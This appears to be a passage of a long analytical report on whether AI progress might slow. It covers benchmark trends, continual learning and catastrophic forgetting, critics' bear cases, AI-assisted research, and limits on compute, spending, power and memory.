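### Whether progress slowed, and who saw the solution coming

The slowdown Karnofsky feared did not happen between 2016 and 2020, and progress in language sped up. Some people thought at the time that a slowdown had started. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and quoted François Chollet, then at Google, who said in December 2017 that image and speech recognition had reached diminishing returns. Chollet had a point about those fields, but there was little left to gain on ImageNet, where the best system already made fewer errors than a trained person in 2015.

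Progress might have gone differently if next-word prediction had stopped improving once models reached the size of GPT. OpenAI increased the number of parameters from about 100 million to 175 billion within two years, and the gains depended on that increase. Karnofsky said only that a slowdown could happen, so the fact that it didn't happen doesn't show that he was wrong to worry.

Several people foresaw part of the solution. LeCun was right that unsupervised learning would be central, and his slides included filling in missing words, but he concentrated on video. In February 2019, he predicted that the next revolution would come from self-supervised learning with "massive amounts of data and very large networks". GPT-3 fit that prediction, although GPT and BERT had already shown that the approach worked.

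Amodei, who had helped to list unsupervised learning as an open problem, has the best claim to have seen early how to get past it. By his own account, his 2017 "big blob of compute" document already included text prediction, and he later helped to get past the problem as a co-author of both the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper. But outsiders couldn't read the document or the list at the time.

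Other experts expected something different. In 2017, Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters, partly because it depended on labelled data. Axios, as quoted by Marcus, reported that Hinton thought entirely new methods would probably be needed, but GPT-3 learned by back-propagation. LeCun came closest to giving a public date when he said in late 2016 that learning from unlabelled data was the challenge of "the next several years". That was about right for text and too optimistic for video.

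### What one favourable case can show

This case shows that a problem can look like a fundamental obstacle to leading researchers and still be solved within a few years, without a breakthrough that anyone recognised in advance. The solution may already be published and need only a better network design and much more computation. Forecasters should therefore not assume that an unsolved problem needs a completely new idea.

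This one case is weak evidence of how often researchers overcome feared obstacles. Under Laplace's rule, one success raises the estimated share overcome within four years from 50% to 67%, but a 95% range still runs from 16% to 99%. The calculation also treats the case as a complete success, which is generous given what happened with video.

Progress on LeCun's other worries has been more mixed. In a 2016 keynote, summarised in O'Reilly's *Obstacles to progress in AI*, he said that significant progress would require breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, reasoning, attention and episodic memory. The transformer, which is built around attention, appeared the next year. Reasoning has improved greatly but unevenly. Memory has hardly improved at all, judging by GPT-5's score of zero for storing new information. Someone who had picked memory from this list as the test case would have drawn a much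 more pessimistic conclusion.

Text prediction also had advantages that another problem may lack. People had already written the training material for other reasons, and researchers could measure the loss on new text within minutes, so they could quickly tell whether a change had helped. Before using this case to predict that researchers will solve another problem, a forecaster should check whether they have a similar supply of data and an equally quick way to measure progress.

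## Slowdown because a research problem resists solution

In 2016, unsupervised learning looked like the problem that might hold AI back. Today the usual candidates are continual learning and sample efficiency (how much a system learns from a given number of examples). Systems are still weak at both, yet overall progress has continued, so we first need a way to tell whether an unsolved problem is slowing the field.

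### How a slowdown would show up

The most useful public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Another Epoch analysis, which dates the change in pace to April 2024, puts the rise at about 15 points a year.

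If the rate halved, the best score would be about 7 points below the trend after a year. Scores vary around the trend line, so Epoch AI also gives a band that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time. For 1 January 2027, the line is at 170 and the band runs from 166 to 176. A best score on the line in October 2026 would fall below the band after about three months if progress stopped, and after about seven if the rate halved. If the rate fell by a quarter, the slowdown would take well over a year to detect.

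One model below the band is weak evidence of a slowdown, because about one in 20 should land there even if nothing has changed. Several in a row would be much stronger evidence, particularly if they came from different companies.

In the summer of 2026, a gap of less than three months between releases might have looked like the start of a slowdown, which shows why patience is necessary. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no other model in Epoch AI's data beat it before September. If that had still been the best score on 17 September, it would have been just below the band. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI gave it about 167, nearly 2 points above the trend line.

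Other things can also look like a slowdown. Scores on a benchmark stop rising when models get nearly everything right, as happened with ImageNet. METR says its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are not long enough, so a flat line above that level would be weak evidence of a slowdown. A company may finish a model and delay its release. Businesses may also be slow to use AI that is already capable enough, which would reduce its economic effect without affecting the index.

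The index can also keep rising while more general ability stalls, if companies train their models for the kinds of tests it includes.

### What happened to the wall of late 2024

In late 2024, news reports claimed that AI had hit a wall. They said that OpenAI and its rivals were using more computation and data in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but were getting less improvement than they had hoped.

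This was partly true. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without the new reasoning training. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. But GPT-4.5 was about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning training, which had been rising by 6 points a year. Pretraining still improved models, but more slowly than reasoning training did.

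The field as a whole sped up. If the older trend had continued, the index would have reached about 145 by September 2026, 20 points below the trend for reasoning models. This comparison exaggerates how much reasoning training contributed, since reasoning models also need pretraining and companies put less effort into models without reasoning training. Still, an Epoch AI report on four capability measures, including METR's time horizon and a composite of maths tests, found a break in the trend for the index and some of the other measures. METR's time horizon started growing 40% faster in October 2024, around the time people were saying that progress had hit a wall.

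A more plausible slowdown came earlier and attracted less attention. The best score rose only from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, more than three times as long as any model since. The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain by several points, so the true rate could have been higher. But if the figures are about right, progress at the frontier was slow for 15 months and then became faster than before. A slowdown therefore has to continue for well over a year before anyone can confidently call it lasting.

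### The case for learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel made the best-known case that continual learning is now the bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten, even though they should be good at short tasks that involve only text.

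Patel was bothered more by the model's failure to retain what it learns than by its first attempt. A human editor also makes mistakes at first, but notices what the audience likes, remembers corrections and improves over months. A model can improve during a session, once Patel has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it loses that understanding when the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played and couldn't learn from notes alone, however good they were.

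Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected much more data on office tasks. He disagreed with two Anthropic researchers, one of whom had said that such jobs would be automated within five years even without further progress. He also rejected the idea that large companies were slow to adopt AI because their managers were set in their ways. He attributed the slow adoption partly to an ability that AI still lacked.

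This resembles the worry about labels in 2016, when each new task needed its own labelled examples. According to Patel, a company that wants a model to learn a skill now has to build a practice environment for it, with a way to score the results. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that a supply chain of companies now builds such environments. He later questioned this practice in his interview with Amodei.

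Still, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He pointed out that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years before his forecast. He also expected the solution to have a huge effect, because copies of a model could pool what they learned in many different jobs. He thought a flawed version would appear first, so people would have some warning.

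Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that people and models differ only in degree in how they learn on the job. He thinks people learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also thought that in most useful tasks something else was holding models back. In programming, for example, they couldn't match a person given three hours, which is too little time for learning on the job to matter much.

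Models can now do much longer programming tasks, so Greenblatt seems to have been right that other weaknesses mattered more in 2025. Longer tasks also make Patel's point more relevant, because a worker can gain more from learning during a longer job.

### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

The obvious solution is to keep training a model after its release, but new training can damage what the model has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Even a model with just two parameters can show how it happens.

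Suppose the model takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs a·x + b·y. It has already learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and its parameters are a = 1 and b = 1. Now it has to learn to output 3 for (1, 0).

| What the program does | a | b | Answer to (1, 1), should be 2 | Answer to (1, 0), should be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trains only on the new lesson | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
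| Trains on the new lesson but penalises changes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Trains on both lessons | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on the new lesson alone changes a but not b, because b has no effect on the answer when y is 0. The model learns the new answer and loses the old one. The third row adds a penalty equal to the square of each parameter's change, so the program reaches a compromise that gets both answers wrong. The last row shows that some values of a and b give both correct answers, but the program had to be trained on the old lesson again to find them.

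A large language model has billions of parameters, most of which probably contribute to many skills, and its training text runs to trillions of words. Developers can't retrain it on all of that text after every working day. They can retrain it on a sample, but then they have to decide which parts of its earlier training it is at risk of forgetting.

Another approach is to leave the original parameters alone and add a few new ones, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers inside a model has about 16.8 million parameters. LoRA leaves the table fixed and adds to it the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Together these have 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many. Removing them restores the original model exactly.

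Someone normally has to train the additions for each new task. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces the additions immediately. This could quickly move information from a document into a model's parameters, but it doesn't resolve which of a worker's experiences are worth keeping, or how to combine hundreds of additions that may interfere with one another.

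Academic research on continual learning is less help than its volume suggests. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) says the field has concentrated on models that learn to recognise new categories, such as birds, without forgetting earlier ones, such as cats. It argues that current methods often fail on other problems, including robot control and remembering higher-level concepts. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also argues that, in hindsight, the field focused on the wrong problems.

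Preventing forgetting would not be enough, because a useful AI employee must also learn from few examples. Suppose Patel gives an AI editor five corrections every working day. After six months, it has about 650, far fewer than the thousands of labelled examples that a new task usually required before GPT-3. An editor that needed thousands of examples would still be a disappointment, even if it never forgot anything. Continual learning and sample efficiency are therefore separate problems.

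The results so far are poor. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from their mistakes by having them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. Epoch AI reported "little evidence of AI learning from experience". The benchmark covers only one board game, which is different from a job, and models might do better on tasks closer to their training. But it tests something close to what Patel complained about, and his complaint still held a year after his essay.

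### Whether notes and retraining could be enough

Many people expect to get around the problem without changing the model's parameters. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, and a long enough window could hold months of work. A model could also keep notes in files and look them up later.

Patel doubts that written summaries can capture enough. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, summarises long sessions to save space, and he found that it often undid improvements that had taken a lot of work because the summary left out the reasons for them. Better summaries might solve this problem, but they seem less likely to work for a skill like playing the saxophone.

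Byrnes has a more fundamental objection, which is that notes help with keeping track of information but not with building new knowledge. He argues that no system of notes could replace the next 20 years a 15-year-old would spend becoming an expert, and that likewise no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

He also explains why a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. In his example, a program learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its parameters over millions of steps. A language model watches the whole process and learns to predict the program's next move, and then its developers freeze its parameters. The model may play like the program did at some stage of its training. But to imitate the learning itself, it would have to achieve with fixed parameters everything the program achieved by changing its own. An ideal learner with unlimited computation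 could do this, but Byrnes thinks a transformer can't. So training a model on the writings of people who learned for years doesn't give it their way of learning.

In Byrnes's favourite thought experiment, a model is trained on data that excludes linear algebra and everything derived from it, then given textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that went beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors it would first have to understand matrices, and it has only a fixed number of layers per token in which to build one idea on another.

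The usual reply is that the model can write down what it has worked out and read it again, as reasoning models already do, so that the next pass through the layers can build on it. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model again has to understand from scratch. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities also carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), so the upper layers can pass their results to the lower layers only about 17 bits at a time. But reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers unusually well.

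Nobody has done the linear algebra experiment, so the argument rests on intuitions about what fits into a pass. Those intuitions have a mixed record. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that the same reasoning would probably have ruled out, ten years ago, a model that could do eight hours of expert programming in an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this needs no real learning, since a person who had read two billion lines of code could do it by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test with ordinary tasks, because he can attribute almost any success to earlier training. Another reader agreed with Byrnes about frozen models but said he had made worse predictions himself by taking this view too simply.

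Byrnes argues only that imitation and longer contexts won't produce true continual learning by themselves. He expects somebody to invent it sooner or later, and he doesn't claim that language models are unintelligent or that they can't lead to superhuman AI.

It doesn't rule out frequent retraining, which does change the parameters. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a contributor to *AI 2027* suggested that companies would fine-tune their models (train them further on new examples) every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs, until someone found a more elegant method. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

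This is plausible for jobs that thousands of customers share, because their corrections add up. It is less convincing for the preferences of a single employer, where the model has only the 650 corrections to learn from. Frequent retraining gets around forgetting, but it still needs good sample efficiency to replace an employee who learns quickly.

### A bear case that can be checked

Thane Ruthenis argued more broadly in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that none of the known ways to improve AI would lead to AGI. In his view, language models have learned a huge number of templates for solving problems and do well on a new problem if it is close to one of them. He thought more training adds templates but doesn't produce the ability to stay on course through a long task as its details become less and less familiar. He accepted the scaling laws but pointed out that they measure how well a model predicts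 text, which a model can improve by memorising more facts.

Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that the gains would keep shrinking with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. The table uses Epoch AI's index.

| Step | Gain in points | Months between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 23 | 6 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 12.4 | 5 | 28 |
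| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.7 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 8 | 4 | 23 |

He was wrong about GPT-5, though that step also includes the change to reasoning training. The later steps were smaller, as he expected, but they came so quickly that progress per year was much faster than between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Companies choose their own version numbers, so the rate of progress matters more than the size of each step.

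He also wrote that software agents break down once the code becomes complex enough. Since then, Epoch AI and METR have built MirrorCode, a test in which models work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. In July 2026, the best model scored 56%. It still failed often, but that score is hard to reconcile with his claim that models were no better at staying on course than in the days of GPT-3.5.

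His forecast for mathematics was, if anything, too optimistic. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was only about 41%. He added that his other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics altogether. AI hasn't done that, but the results of 2026 bring it closer.

Ruthenis could answer that he had already dismissed such evidence as "meaningless benchmark jumps". But then the index can't be used as evidence for or against his view. His claim that reinforcement learning won't generalise far beyond tasks with easily checked answers is still open, because training on one subject and testing on others has produced mixed results.

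His pessimism is limited. He put about 80% on his overall picture, thought the remaining insights were probably few, and guessed that they would take 5 to 15 years. He agrees with Karnofsky on that point.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he helped to create the current approach. He worked on the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and on the sentiment neuron, co-founded OpenAI, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk investment because they knew that more data and computation would produce a better model, while research guaranteed nothing. But the data for pretraining is finite, and he doubted that a hundred times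 more scale would transform everything. So he expected a return to research, this time with big computers.

He said the most fundamental problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and models are like an extreme version of the first. Poor generalisation would explain why a model can excel on a hard test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

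He suspected that companies unintentionally make this worse. They used all the text they could get for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they have to choose what the model practises, and they take inspiration from the tests they want it to do well on.

Sutskever also said that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function gives it an earlier signal by estimating how well it is doing partway through, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He expected value functions to make training more efficient, but thought that anything they achieve could be achieved more slowly without them. They would therefore not fix poor generalisation by themselves.

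Some readers took the interview as a prediction that progress would stop. Sutskever then clarified, The Decoder (2025) reports, that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. The index fits this so far, as the best score rose from 153 when he spoke to about 167 in September 2026, less than ten months later. His company's strategy depends on research mattering more than scale, so he has an interest in that conclusion, just as Amodei has an interest in the opposite one.

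If he is right about test-inspired training, some of those 14 points mean less than they appear to. New kinds of tests are the best check. The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks were designed to be unfamiliar, is evidence against the idea that companies have only been teaching to the test, but the board game results are evidence that something important is missing.

### Ideas on the shelf

Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that if one of these problems did stall scaling, the delay would be short. While language models keep improving with scale, laboratories have little reason to risk money on anything else. Once that improvement stopped, there would be "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume from where it had left off.

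The events of 2024 support him. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model before the reports of a wall appeared, so the next method was ready when people began to doubt the old one. Next-word prediction has a similar history, since researchers had published a version of it by 2015.

But in these cases, a method that worked was already available. Patel draws a different lesson from reasoning models. The method looks simple in hindsight, yet OpenAI needed about a year and a half after GPT-4 to release a first version, and the index rose slowly during most of that time. If developing training on maths and code with checkable answers took that long, a method for learning from vague feedback could take much longer.

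The quality and independence of a laboratory's ideas also matter more than their number. If a laboratory has ten independent ideas, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 40%. If all ten share a hidden flaw, such as needing far more examples than any job provides, having ten is hardly better than having one. LeCun listed memory among the missing breakthroughs in 2016, and researchers have been proposing solutions ever since.

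Abundant computation, however, helps researchers solve such problems. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime of learning, while the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. He concludes that laboratories can test many ideas at roughly the scale of a human lifetime. He also argues that if an algorithm learned as efficiently as the best people and used about as much computation as a brain, companies would already have enough computation for vastly superhuman AI. Finding such an algorithm could therefore end a slowdown very suddenly.

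### AI systems as researchers

Another reply is that AI will solve the remaining problems itself. The contributor to *AI 2027* who expected weekly retraining agreed with Patel about most dates, but gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a human by the end of 2028 instead of 2032. He expected AI to be able to do all the coding by early 2028, and thought a method that intuitively seems four years away might then arrive the same year. Greenblatt likewise thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research before it can match the best people at learning from few examples.

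The argument would be circular if doing research required the missing ability. A good researcher spends years learning which experiments are worth running, mostly from their own failures. A defender of the argument can say that AI research offers so many small improvements within existing concepts that a model wouldn't need to learn much new. This is probably true of making training cheaper, but less obviously true of inventing continual learning.

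In one of the few published measurements, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure should be treated with some caution. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast. The speed-up therefore depends mostly on the last tasks that still need people, and those may be the ones that require long experience.

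Cunningham and colleagues concluded in a September 2026 paper that the feedback loops from AI to AI research were not yet self-sustaining. METR also found no clear acceleration in the efficiency of algorithms, and Epoch AI's index has followed a straight line since September 2024. That line could hide some acceleration, since each point may be harder to gain than the last, or AI's help may be making up for research that is otherwise getting harder. Still, anyone who expects automated research to remove an obstacle is relying on an acceleration that hasn't clearly happened yet.

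### A halt or a lasting gap

A missing ability can stop all progress if further gains in other abilities depend on it, or it can remain a gap while other abilities improve. The difference is easy to overlook because people use the word "bottleneck" for both.

If models had needed labelled examples for every task, a shortage of them could have halted progress in translation, question answering and programming together. The lack of continual learning has so far been a lasting gap that hasn't stopped progress elsewhere. In July 2026, Epoch AI found almost no learning from experience, but also reported that a model scored 56% on programming projects lasting weeks. Since the first chatbots, models have started each session with no memory of earlier ones, yet the index has risen by about 40 points since GPT-4.

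That could change as tasks get longer. An AI doesn't need to learn much during a task that takes a person an hour, and good notes can be enough for one that takes a week. But over a year in a job, a person learns things that nobody could have told them at the start. If tasks above some length require continual learning, progress on them would slow down, and most benchmarks would miss the slowdown because their tasks are shorter. Tests like EBR-bench might then be more informative than an average across all benchmarks.

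A lasting gap can also delay transformative AI without slowing the index, which is roughly what Patel expected. How much this matters depends on which part of Karnofsky's definition AI has to meet. AI probably needs to learn on the job to do most of the world's jobs at the same cost as human workers. It may be able to drive a scientific revolution without that ability if a company can retrain its models every few weeks on what earlier models discovered.

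## Slowdown because compute, data or money runs short

AI progress could slow even if today's methods keep working, because companies might not be able to buy enough computation or find enough text to keep improving their models at the same rate.

### Why computation has grown so fast

Developers have increased the computation in their largest language-model training runs about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of this growth and better chips for the rest. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023, which together give growth of about 5.2-fold a year.

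The growth began well before 2020. It was 4.4 times a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Longterm Wiki. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the past decade's growth to spending that rose about 2.5 times a year and chips that improved about 1.5 times a year.

Spending on AI can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If that spending doubled every year while the world economy stayed the same size, it would exceed world output in under seven years. The trend could continue only if economic growth accelerated dramatically, presumably because of AI itself.

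*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, estimates when spending on AI training will reach its limit. It says a training system with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and its 2026 successor in Abilene, Texas, costs $22–28 billion. At that pace, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which is borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which is probably implausible unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once budgets stop growing, computation grows only as fast as chips improve, which the essay estimates at 1.4 times a year. Computation grows 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but at that slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49 times a year, it would take 19.

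Similar warnings have been premature. In early 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun", because training was expensive and chips were scarce. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation as a well-known model of 2012, an increase of about 5.3 times a year. Growth since 2020 has been almost as fast, because companies were willing to pay far more. They could afford this partly because the sums were small next to their profits, which is no longer true.

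Growth in training compute may already have slowed a little. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a podcast recorded in 2025, one of its researchers thought the rate was probably below fivefold a year and would fall to between 2.5 and 3 times a year once training runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI calculates elsewhere that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018. A company gains little by stretching a run past six months or so, since it could start later with better chips and methods and finish just as soon.

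Outsiders would have trouble seeing such a change. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The podcast's researchers nevertheless expected a run of 10^29 operations by 2030. That is 200 times as many as Grok 4 used, but reaching it by the end of 2030 requires growth of only about 2.6 times a year.

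The leading companies can also grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computation every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can grow no faster than the world's chip supply.

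### What companies plan to spend

Companies are still increasing their investment. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. The top of that range fell by $5 billion in October only because suppliers delivered capacity to Microsoft late. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

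Spending estimates for 2027 vary, partly because they cover different companies. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects five large technology companies and the data-centre firm CoreWeave to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for 2027. Morgan Stanley includes specialised data-centre operators and expects about $1.66 trillion, according to *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026).

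Growth in computation can slow even when spending rises. If spending rises from $800 billion to between $1 trillion and $1.16 trillion, and chips improve by 49%, companies will add 1.9 to 2.2 times as much computation in 2027 as in 2026, below the current growth rate of 2.5 times a year.

The money increasingly comes from lenders and shareholders. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut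 their AI budgets, but they answered between May and July, before the latest fall in technology shares.

J.P. Morgan Private Bank is more optimistic, Peters explains in *Continued Pessimism About AI Stocks Is Unjustified*, a column published in Arabic. The bank expects the companies' cash flow after investment to reach its lowest point in 2027 and become positive again in 2028. That forecast depends partly on slower growth in capital spending, which reassures investors but may also slow the growth of computation.

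### Power, memory and building time

Companies can't immediately buy more computation if nobody has built the factories and power stations it requires. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company has to wait at each level of investment.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
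| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to construction. Investors also prefer to see how one round of spending pays off before they commit to a much larger one, so longer construction delays their next decision. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would move the first trillion-dollar collection of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. Some projects go much faster, and xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days, but even fast builders need chips and electricity from slower industries.

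OpenAI's growth shows how soon electricity could become a limit. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If capacity kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 implies slower growth than that.

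Local limits come sooner. Moody's reports that connecting to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, so several American projects plan to generate their own power. The November 2026 midterm results also showed strong local opposition to data centres.

Memory is another limit. AI chips need fast memory beside the processor, and manufacturers have already sold almost all of their AI memory for 2027 and 2028. A company with enough money, land and electricity would still have to wait if it couldn't get memory.

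Epoch AI nevertheless argues in *AI in 2030* that growth can probably continue until 2030. It considers a shortage of chips or energy one of the most credible reasons growth might not continue, along with strict regulation and a change in investors' mood.

### How much a slowdown in computation would matter

An illustrative calculation shows the possible effect. Suppose the next large improvement in AI requires 100 times as much computation. If computation grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

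ln 100 / ln g.

Algorithmic progress shortens the wait because better methods achieve more with the same computation. If methods become three times as efficient every year, g is three times as large.

| Growth in computation | Wait without algorithmic progress | Wait with algorithmic progress of 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.4 times a year | 13.7 years | 3.2 years |

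The fall in growth would slow AI progress dramatically if algorithms did not improve. With algorithmic progress, the wait would be less than twice as long, and AI would still advance quickly by the standards of most technologies.

Existing AI abilities would also become cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and methods would cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if investment stalled. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI depends partly on cost, so a system that is capable enough but too expensive could meet it later without becoming more capable.

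### Whether better methods depend on more computation

The second column of waits assumes that algorithmic progress continues at the same rate when computation slows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that.

Earlier research estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. At small scale, all the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times over the LSTM, an older network design for sequences.

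They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the advantage of the transformer grew with scale. It needed about one eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, but about one twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extending the two curves gave these gains at 2023 levels of computation:

- replacing the LSTM with the transformer: 352 times
- dividing computation better between parameters and data: 3.7 times
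- other improvements: 2.6 times

The product is about 3,400, and the two gains that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The past trend in algorithmic progress may therefore partly reflect growth in computation. If a company had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips each year, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing. A researcher comparing the two would have measured rapid algorithmic progress every year, although nobody had discovered anything new. That measured progress would have stopped if computation had stopped growing.

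This evidence is limited because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 comes from extending the curves to about a million times as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and almost everything discovered after 2023, and they relied on other people's estimates of the effect of better training data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, accepts the finding but suggests a more hopeful interpretation, that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because computation was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for methods that help at a fixed scale. Nobody has tested this on the whole field, since computation has grown throughout the period.

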